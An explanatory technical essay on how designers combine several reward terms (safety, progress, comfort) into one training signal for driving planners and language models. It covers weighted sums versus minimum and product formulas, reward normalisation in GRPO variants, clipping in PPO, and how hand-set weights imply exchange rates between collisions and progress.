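# Setting the weights in a multi-part reward: by hand or by learning, and how a safety objective gets neglected

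## Several rewards, one training signal

A multi-part reward is a set of scores that together describe what a machine-learning system should do. An automated car, for example, should avoid collisions, make progress and give its passengers a smooth ride, and engineers can measure each of these separately. But training usually uses a single number, so the scores have to be combined, commonly by giving each one a weight that sets how much it counts. The weights matter most when one of the scores measures safety, because a driving system can often improve its other scores by slightly lowering that one.

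### How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which, at each time step, the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that grades the consequence. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, and the probability it gives to action *a* in state *s* is written π_θ(a | s), where θ is the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In driving, the action may be a steering command or a trajectory, the path the car is to follow over the next few seconds. The goal of training is to find the parameters that give the highest expected reward.

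A loss is a number that training pushes down. Where the aim is a high reward, the loss is usually the expected reward with a minus sign in front, sometimes with further terms added. To lower it, the training program works out how much the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. This list of sensitivities is the gradient, and a gradient step moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest policy-gradient methods, with *J* for the expected reward, the direction of the step is

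$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\right]$$

The second factor is the direction that makes action *a* more probable, and *R*, the reward for that action, sets the size of the step. A large reward produces a large step towards the action, and a negative reward produces a step away from it. Over many thousands of steps, probability shifts towards the actions with higher rewards.

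*R* in this formula is a single number, but driving well involves several goals. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the reward terms in the driving literature into safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. A safety term may be a fixed penalty for any collision, or a penalty that grows as the time left before a collision shrinks. Progress terms often reward distance covered or speed, and comfort terms penalise hard acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner found no agreed standard for any of these that a designer could copy into a reward.

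### The reward vector and the weighted sum

Each separately measured part of what is wanted is a reward dimension, and the list of scores that one trajectory gets on all the dimensions is its reward vector. Scalarisation is the step that turns the vector into the one number that training optimises. Its commonest form is the weighted sum, also called linear scalarisation:

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Here *r_i* is the score on dimension *i* and *w_i* is the weight on it.

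For example, a car that comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road can squeeze past or stay behind. Each trajectory gets scores between 0 and 1, which are invented here. Squeezing past scores 0.6 on safety, because the gap is tight, and 0.9 on both comfort and progress. With weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.2 for comfort and 0.3 for progress, the sum is 0.30 + 0.18 + 0.27 = 0.75. The table compares the two trajectories under two sets of weights.

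| Trajectory | Safety | Comfort | Progress | *R* with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | *R* with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Stay behind | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The scores are the same in both columns of results, but the preferred trajectory is different. Training with the first set of weights makes waiting more likely, and training with the second makes squeezing past more likely.

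Without weights, we can't say which trajectory is better overall. Staying behind is better on safety and worse on progress, so if these two trajectories are the only ones available, both are Pareto-optimal, meaning neither can be improved on one dimension without a loss on another. The same problem arises in the gradient step. Each reward dimension has its own gradient, and these gradients can point in conflicting directions, but the parameters can only move one way at a time. A weighted sum resolves the conflict by multiplying each gradient by its weight and adding the results, so a dimension with a weight of zero has no influence on the step.

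Some systems delay weighting the rewards. *EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a driving planner that keeps the rewards separate while it compares candidate trajectories, then passes a sample of those that no other candidate dominates to the next round. (One trajectory dominates another if it does at least as well on every dimension and strictly better on at least one.) The paper calls this approach scalarisation-free, but it still uses a weighted sum of the rewards to update the planner's parameters, "to make the problem computationally tractable". Weighted sums have known limits, including that they can miss some good compromises whatever the weights, but it is hard to train a system without some way of combining its rewards into a single number.

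A badly chosen weight can make crashing the better-rewarded choice, even when each term in the reward looks sensible on its own. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a case from earlier work on reward design in which a stationary obstacle blocks a car and the reward includes a small penalty for each time step without progress. Suppose that penalty is 0.1 and the penalty for a collision is 10. The car then loses as much reward by waiting a hundred steps as by crashing, and if the obstacle will stay there longer than that, crashing into it gives the higher reward.

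### Where the weights come from

The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. People choose hand-set weights before training, by judgment or by a search over trial runs, and then keep them fixed. People also set weights by hand for choosing among finished trajectories. The planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) predicts a separate score for each aspect of driving. To rank its candidates, it uses a benchmark's standard weights on the first version of that benchmark, and on the second it uses weights that its designers adjusted.

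Jointly trained reward weights are parameters of the model, like those in its neural network, so the gradient steps that update the policy also change these weights in whatever direction lowers the combined loss. Jiao and colleagues tried this, and their description of the planner allows the weights to be "either manually defined or learned during training".

Adaptive weights also change during training, but a separate rule changes them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, train language models to solve mathematics problems correctly and in few words. A correct answer earns a basic reward plus a bonus for brevity, and a control rule reduces the bonus when accuracy drops. The rule is meant to protect accuracy, so it would reduce the bonus even where a larger one made the total reward easier to raise.

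Weights can also be learned from human judgments. People compare or rank examples of behaviour, and a fitting procedure searches for the reward that best reproduces their choices. In language model training, this usually produces a complete reward model, a network that predicts how people would grade a response, but the same method can estimate the weights on dimensions that someone has already named. It is easy to confuse this method with joint training, which also learns the weights but evaluates them only by a loss that they help define, rather than by how well they match people's judgments.

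### The NAVSIM scores

Jiao and colleagues tested their planner mainly on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024). The planner receives the sensor data for one moment from a recorded drive and commits to a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car under test, called the "ego" vehicle, along that trajectory in steps of a tenth of a second. Other road users in the simulation do not react to the car. Five subscores grade the result.

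| Subscore | What it measures | Possible values | Part in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Whether the car causes a collision; hitting a static object gives the middle value | 0, ½ or 1 | Multiplier |
| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Whether the car stays on the drivable surface | 0 or 1 | Multiplier |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether the car keeps a minimum time margin, on the assumption that it holds its speed and heading | 0 or 1 | Weight 5 |
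| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover | 0 to 1 | Weight 5 |
| Comfort (C) | Whether acceleration and jerk stay under set limits | 0 or 1 | Weight 2 |

The total is the PDM Score, or PDMS, after the Predictive Driver Model, an earlier planner that used the same scoring function to choose among its own proposals:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

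Under PDMS, a car that causes no collision, stays on the road, keeps its time margin, rides smoothly and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If it leaves the road, the score is 0. If instead it breaks the time margin, the score drops to 0.50. PDMS treats collisions and road departures as multipliers, so good progress cannot make up for either. The time margin is part of the weighted average, where losing it lowers the score as much as going from full progress to none.

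Dauner and colleagues took the weights 5, 5 and 2 from the earlier planner and from a 2023 driving competition. They call the choice robust because the top three entries in their own competition kept their places under equal weights. That is some evidence that the weights matter little when ranking finished planners, but it does not show that a planner would learn the same behaviour if the weights in its training reward changed. Designers can train with one set of weights and report benchmark scores under another. *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives the formula for a second version of the benchmark, which adds driving direction and traffic lights to the multipliers, and lane keeping and a further comfort measure to the average.

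The benchmark computes PDMS for each scene and then averages the results, so *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to subscores that are already averaged over the dataset. For TransFuser, one of the baseline planners, Dauner and colleagues report 97.7 on NC, 92.8 on DAC, 79.2 on EP, 92.8 on TTC and 100 on comfort. Applying the formula to these averages gives about 80.1, but the published PDMS is 84.0. We would expect a gap in this direction if failures cluster in the same scenes, since a scene that already scores zero for leaving the road loses nothing more when other subscores fail too.

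### Two senses of collapse

Researchers often use "collapse" to describe two different failures of a multi-part reward. In weight collapse, the weights concentrate on one or a few dimensions and the other weights fall towards zero. In objective collapse, the score on a dimension stagnates or gets worse while the combined score improves, whether or not any weight has changed.

Either can happen without the other. If the weights in the cyclist example stay fixed at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 while training moves the policy from staying behind to squeezing past, the combined score rises from 0.62 to 0.84 and safety falls from 1.0 to 0.6. The opposite could happen with comfort on NAVSIM. Dauner and colleagues found that nearly all the planners they tested got full marks for comfort, and they attribute this to imitation of smooth human driving. A planner trained partly by imitation might therefore ride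 just as comfortably even if the weight on comfort fell to zero.

The comfort column also shows how unequal the dimensions can be. A car can get a perfect score on comfort, unlike on the safety dimensions, without taking any account of traffic. The crudest baseline on the benchmark, which holds its current speed and heading, scores 100 on comfort but only 68.0 on avoiding at-fault collisions and 57.8 on staying within the drivable area, for a PDMS of 20.6.

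Jiao and colleagues call the failure they met both "mode collapse" and "reward collapse", but "reward collapse" already had another meaning. Song and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, use it for reward models that, after training on human rankings, give the same distribution of rewards for every prompt. Lee and colleagues use it for language models whose answers become too short to reason well, so accuracy falls along with length. *RAGEN-2* (2026) uses it for a drift during training towards prompts on which every attempt earns much the same reward.

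Jiao and colleagues reported that their planner drove far worse with jointly trained weights than with any they set by hand. They concluded that the model had favoured the dimensions on which the loss was easy to reduce, at the expense of safety. If that is right in general, learning the weights leads to neglect of safety, and designers have good reason to set them by hand. But this would not show that hand-set weights prevent the neglect, because safety also fell in the cyclist example, where the weights were fixed.

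## Choosing the combining formula and the scale

Squeezing past the cyclist scored highest under the second set of weights because the gain in progress outweighed the loss in safety. Every weighted sum allows a gain in one score to offset a loss in another, at a rate set by the weights. Other formulas limit this trade-off, so a designer has to choose the formula before the weights. The scale of the scores also matters, because a score that varies widely between trajectories can dominate training even when its weight is small.

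### The sum, the minimum and the product

In a weighted sum, improving dimension *i* raises the total by *w_i* times the improvement, whatever the dimension's current score. With equal weights, going from 0.1 to 0.2 on safety raises the total as much as going from 0.9 to 1.0 on comfort.

The worst-dimension rule, or Chebyshev scalarisation, ignores every dimension except the one that falls furthest short:

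$$R = -\max_i \, w_i \,(z_i - r_i)$$

Here *z_i* is the best score that dimension *i* can reach, so the term in brackets is the shortfall from that score. If every *z_i* is 1 and the weights are equal, the rule ranks trajectories by their lowest score. Squeezing past the cyclist has shortfalls of 0.4 on safety and 0.1 on both comfort and progress. Its total would rise only if it were safer, not if it were slightly faster or smoother.

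This makes for awkward training, since the gradient follows one dimension at a time and jumps to another whenever a different shortfall becomes the largest. A smooth version of the rule spreads the gradient out:

$$R_\mu = -\mu \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - r_i)}{\mu}\right)$$

The smaller μ is, the more closely the formula follows the worst dimension. For squeezing past, with all weights at 1 and μ = 0.1, safety gets 91% of the gradient and the other two dimensions get about 4.5% each. At μ = 1, safety gets only 40%, close to an equal split.

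The product multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

$$R = \prod_i r_i^{\,w_i}$$

A small improvement on dimension *i* now raises the total by *w_i R / r_i* times that improvement, so with equal weights, raising the lowest score helps most. With all exponents at 1, squeezing past scores 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.486, and a small gain in safety raises the total one and a half times as much as the same gain in progress. A zero on any dimension makes the whole product zero, which is how PDMS treats collisions and road departures. This is a drawback in training, because a car that both collides and leaves the road gets no reward for learning to stay on the road while it still collides.

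Both formulas give the most influence to the lowest-scoring dimension, which may not be safety. The lowest score for staying behind the cyclist is 0.4, on progress, while the lowest for squeezing past is 0.6. With equal weights, the worst-dimension rule therefore ranks squeezing past higher, and so does the product, by 0.486 to 0.36. Under either formula, the designer still has to decide how much safety counts. To reverse the ranking, they would have to give safety more than 1.5 times the weight of progress under the worst-dimension rule, or raise the safety score to a power of about 1.6 in the product.

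### Compromises that no weights select

Three invented policies illustrate another limit of weighted sums. Policy A keeps the car parked, policy B drives cautiously, and policy C drives fast and ignores danger. In the table, *w* is the weight on safety and 1 − *w* is the weight on progress.

| Policy | Safety | Progress | Weighted sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | *w* | 0 | 0 |
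| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2025 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 − *w* | 0 | 0 |

Either *w* or 1 − *w* is at least 0.5, so A or C has a higher weighted sum than B for every choice of weights, even though B is Pareto-optimal and is the only one of the three that people would want to ride in. B has the highest minimum and the highest product. With unequal weights, B still wins under the worst-dimension rule if safety's weight is between about 0.36 and 0.64.

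The reason is that, on a plot of safety against progress, B lies just inside the straight line from A to C. Choosing the highest weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge in from the far corner until it touches a point, and the edge always meets A or C first. The set of all Pareto-optimal outcomes is called the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), which deals with networks that learn several tasks at once, states the general result that weighted sums reach only the convex part of the front, where it bulges outwards. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Hu and colleagues challenged recent claims that weighted sums do consistently well in practice. They worked out exactly when a weighted sum can reach the whole front for under-parametrised models, roughly those too small to do every task perfectly, and concluded that the limitation is inherent. Their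 experiments on a real dataset suggested that specialised multi-task optimisers can help find balanced solutions.

Evenly spaced weights need not give evenly spaced compromises, even on a front that bulges outwards, as Das and Dennis described in 1997. Suppose that the best attainable pairs of safety *s* and progress *p* satisfy *s*^1.1 + *p*^1.1 = 1, a curve that lies only slightly outside the straight line. With equal weights, the best choice is 0.53 on both. Raising safety's weight from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the choice to 0.91 on safety and 0.12 on progress. A designer who searches over weights in steps of 0.05 would see the car go directly from moderately careful to almost stationary.

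The weighted sum has a good defense if the car can mix A and C. A car that follows A on half its trips and C on the other half averages 0.5 on both dimensions, which is better than B on each. B is then no longer Pareto-optimal, and the sum loses nothing by rejecting it. This defense holds quite widely. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work proving that in a standard class of reinforcement learning problems the set of achievable average scores is convex, so it has no dents for a weighted sum to miss.

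Even so, training on the sum does not favor an even mixture of A and C. At equal weights, A, C and every blend of the two score 0.5. At a safety weight of 0.51, the best policy is to choose A on every trip.

Mixing is acceptable when only the total matters. A delivery company can reasonably run some vans for speed and others for economy, because it cares about total fuel and hours over the month. Mixing is unacceptable when each trip has to meet a standard by itself, most clearly when the harm is irreversible. Road safety is an example, because the passengers on a C trip get nothing from the A trips that other people took.

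A designer who uses the minimum must therefore also decide whether to take it before or after averaging over trips. If the designer averages first, the mixture's minimum is 0.5, which beats B. Taking the minimum on each trip and then averaging rules out mixing, because the mixture scores 0 and loses to B if B scores 0.45 on every trip.

### Whether one number is enough

The minimum and the product are also single numbers, so the three-policy example counts against weighted sums but leaves open whether a single number can express every goal. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton were optimistic in 2021, hypothesising that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They first establish that Silver and his co-authors mean a scalar, or single-number, reward, and think it can represent weighted combinations of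 objectives and attitudes to risk. Silver and his co-authors knew of methods that keep the objectives separate, but saw them as solutions to special cases and preferred the general solution, a preference that Vamplew and colleagues dispute.

The choice depends largely on what the designer knows before training starts. If someone can write down how good each possible outcome is overall, a scalar reward can represent that judgment, including a strong aversion to collisions. Some goals do not have this form. For example, a fleet owner may want the lowest of the long-run averages to be as high as possible and be willing to mix options. Half A and half C is then the best available plan, but no fixed score per trip makes it strictly best, because the average score of a mixture always lies between the scores of its parts. People also change their minds about trade-offs, and a policy trained on a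 single number must then be retrained.

Engineers who look only at the total reward would not notice if an objective such as safety collapsed. Training may need a single number for the gradient step, but engineers can keep the full reward vector for every other purpose.

### A weight is not an influence

Even with the right formula and sensible weights, a dimension can have little or no effect on training. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models, shows why. For each prompt or driving scene the policy produces a group of attempts. The training program adds up each attempt's rewards to get its total *R*, then compares the totals within the group:

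$$A = \frac{R - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The result, *A*, is the attempt's advantage, which replaces the raw reward in the policy gradient. Attempts that score above the group's average become more probable and those below it become less probable, so only reward differences within the group affect the update.

Suppose that 1% of a planner's trajectories end in a collision and that each group contains 8 trajectories. If collisions occur independently, the chance that a group contains none is 0.99⁸, or about 92%. In those groups every trajectory has the same safety score, so subtracting the mean leaves zero, whatever the weight. A group would need 69 trajectories to have an even chance of containing at least one collision. Real collisions cluster in difficult scenes, so the share of groups without one is even higher than this calculation suggests. A graded measure, such as the smallest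 gap to another road user, would help more than any weight, since it differs between trajectories that all end safely.

When every response in a group gets the same safety score, the other rewards determine the advantages. If comfort is the only score that varies, its weight appears in both the numerator and denominator of the formula and cancels, so a comfort weight of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in language-model agents that received a small extra reward for their predictions. Its experiments varied the coefficient on the extra reward over a tenfold range, but the largest advantages stayed between about 7 and 9 in size, with no trend, and training collapsed at every setting.

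When several rewards vary and have equal weights, the one with the largest spread has the most influence on the total. For example, a pass-or-fail safety score with a 1% failure rate has a standard deviation of about 0.1. If a graded comfort score is independent of safety and has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the same weight, it will have much more influence. Variance is the standard deviation squared, and the variances of independent scores add, so the total variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10, and comfort accounts for 90% of it. For the two to have equal influence, the safety weight would have to be three times as large.

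Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general relation for very large groups. With σ_i for the standard deviation of reward *i*, σ for that of the total, and *X_i* for the sum of the covariances of reward *i* with the other rewards (a covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together), the correlation between a reward and the advantage is

$$\text{Corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + X_i}{\sigma\,\sigma_i}$$

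For independent scores this reduces to σ_i / σ, which gives 0.95 for comfort and 0.32 for safety. The result can be worse when the two scores conflict, as they do if hard braking prevents collisions but upsets passengers. With a correlation of −0.5 between safety and comfort, the covariance is −0.015, and the numerator for safety becomes 0.010 − 0.015, which is negative. Safer trajectories then tend to get lower advantages, so training works against safety even though safety and comfort have the same positive weight. In this example the sign flips once the correlation falls below −1/3.

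*SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang et al., 2026) tested how large a mismatch of scale training can tolerate. The paper is mainly about language-model agents that bring a power grid back within its limits after a fault, but it isolates the scale problem in a small simulated task. The task has two kinds of violation, one with large severity numbers and one with small numbers that is urgent. A reward for the share of total severity removed led to recovery in 0% of cases, over 16 training runs with different random seeds. A reward that measured progress on each kind of violation relative to that kind's own severity led to recovery in 100%. Rewarding the number of violations cleared led to recovery in 80%.

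The failure appeared when the large severities were about 4 times the small ones and was complete from a ratio of 8. At a ratio of 4, eliminating the small violation earns as much as reducing the large one by a quarter. Zhou and colleagues measured a ratio of 286 in a simulator of building energy use, so mismatches this large occur without anyone contriving them. Scale seems to be the main cause of the failure, because all the rewards did equally well when the severities matched. The successful reward also differed from the failed one in other ways, including a penalty for making a remaining violation worse, but adding that penalty to the counting reward left its recovery at 80%.

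### Normalising each reward separately

The obvious remedy is to put every reward on the same scale before adding. Ichihara and colleagues do this inside each group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}, \qquad A = \sum_i w_i A_i$$

Their own method sets every *w_i* to 1. With *K* uncorrelated rewards, each then has a correlation of 1/√*K* with the advantage, whatever its original spread.

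They tried it on translation from English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Ordinary GRPO raised the readability score of a small Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. The model scored well on readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped writing Japanese. Another language model, used as a judge, picked its output over the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. Training with normalised rewards gave 0.69 on readability and 0.66 on accuracy, and the judge picked that model's output 68.8% of the time. The damage from ordinary GRPO varied by model, and two other models trained with it still beat their untrained versions.

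Normalisation lost most of its advantage over plain GRPO when the reward was improved. In translation into Chinese, 68.7% of the Llama model's outputs after GRPO were not in Chinese, against 5.6% with normalisation. After Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for output in the wrong language, those shares fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge's preference rates were close, at 71.5% for GRPO and 74.0% with normalisation. Normalising by a fixed mean and spread, estimated before training, also prevented the failure, which suggests that having a sensible scale matters more than how it is obtained.

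Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward in the same way, apply the weights afterwards, and then rescale the sum over the whole training batch so that its size does not grow with the number of rewards. They did this partly for a different reason, which is that normalising the total discards information and can even erase the difference between reward vectors with equal sums. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two attempts, the first of which fails both. GRPO gives the attempts advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives −1.41 and 1.41 when the second passes both, so passing both is reinforced more strongly than passing one.

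On a task in which language models call software tools and are rewarded for correct calls and correct format, the gains over GRPO were consistent but modest. Over five runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. Liu and colleagues also tried leaving out the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy barely changed, at 29.3%, but correct formatting fell to 0%.

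Their mathematics experiments more closely resemble the neglect of a safety objective, because one reward was much easier to earn than the other. The models got one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models write). Under both methods, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached a nearly full length score within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered and kept rising with GDPO, but with GRPO it recovered less and began to fall again after about 400 steps. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

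| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Separate normalisation reduced the loss of accuracy but did not prevent it. Lowering the weight on length did not help much either. When Liu and colleagues cut it from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, the share of over-long answers to the AIME problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Their explanation is that a model tends to maximise the easy reward regardless of the weights, unless the weights differ enough to offset the difference in difficulty.

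Giving the length reward only when the answer was correct did help. The length score is then multiplied by the correctness score before being added to the sum. Accuracy under GDPO rose above that of the original model, and more answers ran over the limit. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 now produced a steady rise in over-long answers, as a designer would expect.

Later work supports this account of the problem but disagrees about the fix. *Two is better than one* (2026) compares the two ways of adding rewards, with everything else fixed, on a small language model that learns from signals such as its own certainty. With a plain sum, the reward with the higher variance dominated, and accuracy peaked early and then drifted down. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately. However, *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists four attempts at per-reward normalisation,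 none of which beat a simpler method that gave the other rewards only for correct answers. This is weak evidence, because the list summarises in-house logs and one of the four runs ended when the machine ran out of memory. Still, the paper's explanation of what went wrong with the plainest version is believable. That version had five rewards, and when five uncorrelated rewards are on an equal scale, each supplies only a fifth of the variance, even the most important one.

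Giving every reward equal influence is itself a choice of priorities, and probably the wrong one for safety. Ichihara and colleagues warn that equal weights may be unsuitable where priorities differ, and give safety versus style as an example. Weights can restore the priority only if they are applied after normalisation, because normalising each reward cancels any weight already applied to it.

Rare collisions remain a problem. In the 92% of groups without one, the normalised safety reward is still zero for every trajectory. When one trajectory in a group of eight collides, its safety advantage is −2.65 and that of each of the other seven is 0.38, whether the collision penalty is 1 or 100. With graded safety scores, normalisation can instead amplify noise when all eight trajectories are about equally safe, because it divides their small differences by a tiny spread. *RAGEN-2* gives a lower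 bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimate that is inversely proportional to the reward variance, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the bound. A fixed scale estimated over many scenes avoids this problem but can go out of date as the policy or the data change.

More refined normalisation does not necessarily change the balance between rewards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards, but when combined with GDPO, it multiplies the whole advantage by one common factor. This changes the size of the training step but not each reward's share of it. The paper claims that the method is compatible with GDPO but does not claim a general improvement over it.

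### Weighting after clipping

The point at which the weights enter can matter for another reason. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and very widely used training method, limits how far the policy can move in one round of updates. Let ρ be the probability that the new policy gives to an action, divided by the probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

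where the clip function holds ρ inside a window, often from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good action has become 20% more probable, the formula stops rewarding any further increase and the gradient for that action is zero. The same happens to a bad action that has become 20% less probable.

Most systems combine the advantages first and clip the total. Ambadkar and colleagues clip each dimension separately and then apply the weights. They prove that both orders give the same gradient when ρ is within the clipping range. Outside that range, the gradients can differ only if some dimensions have positive advantages and others have negative ones.

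In an example from the paper, adapted here to driving, an action has an advantage of +1 on progress and −0.9 on safety. Each has a weight of one half, so the total is +0.05. If the action has already become more than 20% more probable, clipping the total makes the gradient zero, which removes the safety term along with the progress term. Clipping each term separately removes only the progress term, and the remaining safety term of −0.45 pushes the action's probability back down.

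To test this, Ambadkar and colleagues trained simulated robots to handle many trade-offs with one policy. They scored the results by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that the discovered policies match or beat. A two-legged humanoid trading speed against energy scored 1.50 (in units of 100,000) when the program applied the weights first, 2.67 when it also normalised each advantage before adding, and 3.76 when it applied the weights after clipping. The corresponding scores were 1.53, 1.60 and 1.91 for a four-legged robot, and 1.23, 1.25 and 1.30 for a one-legged hopper, which gained much less.

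Ambadkar and colleagues also report that combining advantages early cancels up to 65% of their total size, and they treat this as lost learning signal. That interpretation calls for caution, because their own proof shows that inside the clipping window the late method adds the same opposing terms and produces the same gradient. The late method also does not always favor safety. If the action in the example had instead become more than 20% *less* probable, separate clipping would remove the safety term and keep the progress term, which pushes the dangerous action's probability back up. The method slows any large change on which the dimensions disagree, whether the action has become more or less probable.

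## Setting the weights by hand

Normalising the rewards makes each weight's influence roughly match its size, but someone still has to choose the weights. To do this by hand, a designer decides how much progress one collision should cancel, converts that rate into weights, checks which behaviour they favour, and compares trial runs to see whether other weights work better.

The best argument for setting the weights by hand is that the trade-off between safety and progress is a value judgment, and hand-set weights let other people read and dispute it. The weights also stay fixed during a training run, so gradient updates cannot lower the loss by shrinking the weight on safety. Being able to read the weights helps little if the designer doesn't know what trade-off they imply, and the driving literature suggests that this is common.

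### Exchange rates

Suppose a reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 1,000 points per collision. A car that crashes once every 1.5 km gains 1,500 points and loses 1,000 over that distance, so it scores higher than a parked car, which gets 0. At one collision per kilometre, the two score the same. The ratio of the weights therefore determines how many metres of progress offset one collision, and so the crash rate above which parking scores higher than driving.

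Rescaling the scores makes the exchange rate harder to see. If the progress score is the share of a 500-metre route that the car has covered, and the collision score is 0 or 1, the weights must be 500 for progress and 1,000 for safety to keep the same rate of one crash per kilometre of progress. Divided by their sum, these weights become one third and two thirds, which looks cautious even though the rate hasn't changed.

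Time steps can also make the rate hard to see. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe a published reward for a simulated roundabout that gives the car points equal to its speed in metres per second, up to 5, every tenth of a second, and subtracts 0.1 each time. At 5 metres per second, the car gets 9.8 points per metre. The penalty for a collision is 10 points, which cancels the reward for about one metre of driving at that speed.

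Knox and colleagues suggest choosing a rate on principle by measuring every term in money, so that a designer can add the terms without weights. Some prices already exist. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure that government agencies use to weigh small changes in the risk of death against costs. If a kilometre of travel brings a net benefit of $0.50 (an invented figure), one death cancels the benefit of 23.2 million km. Other terms are harder to price. The penalties for breaking traffic laws, for example, include fines, lost time and occasionally prison, which have no obvious common unit.

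### Testing the rewards against human drivers

A designer can test a set of weights before training by calculating the total reward for a few trips that people would rank without hesitation. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten closely. For nine of the ten, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, a car that never leaves its parking place, and a car that completes the trip.

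| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving, from the paper that introduced the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| City driving, with imitation before reinforcement learning | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving, with a separate motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| City driving, with a target speed set by the simulator | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
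| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first seven of the nine rewards score the crash above staying parked. One of the seven comes from a racing game, where nobody would expect real safety standards, but the other six are for ordinary driving. All nine score a completed trip highest, so a policy that can drive well has a reason to avoid crashing. The error matters when the policy drives badly and the realistic alternative is to stay parked.

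For the last two rewards, the next step is to find the crash rate at which driving and parking are equally good. With *G* for the total reward of a trip, the number of completed trips needed to offset each crash is

$$n = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{complete}} - G_{\text{parked}}}$$

For the intersection this gives (−1 + 10.1)/(0.8 + 1), or about 5.06 successful crossings per collision. A car that crashed on one crossing in seven would therefore score higher by driving than by parking. Each crossing is about 20 metres long and the crash comes halfway, so the break-even rate is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02, or 0.11 km per collision.

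The reward for driving through crowds breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (The preprint lists a crash total of −515.71, which would give 0.20 km. The total in the table is calculated from the paper's reward formula and gives the published 1.02 km.) This rate depends on the time limit as well as the weights, because the parked car loses 1 point per second until the 120-second limit. Doubling the limit to 240 seconds would lower the break-even rate to 0.42 km per collision with the same weights.

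Knox and colleagues compared these rates with police-reported crashes in the United States. The stricter of the two rewards would still favour driving for a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk driver aged 16 or 17. That ratio implies that the drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 km per collision. They had assumed that alcohol multiplies the risk by 37, so a sober teenager would drive about 75,000 km per collision. A designer who gives 1 point per metre would have to set the collision penalty at about 2 million points to require driving as safe as the drunk teenager's, and at about 75 million to require driving as safe as the sober teenager's.

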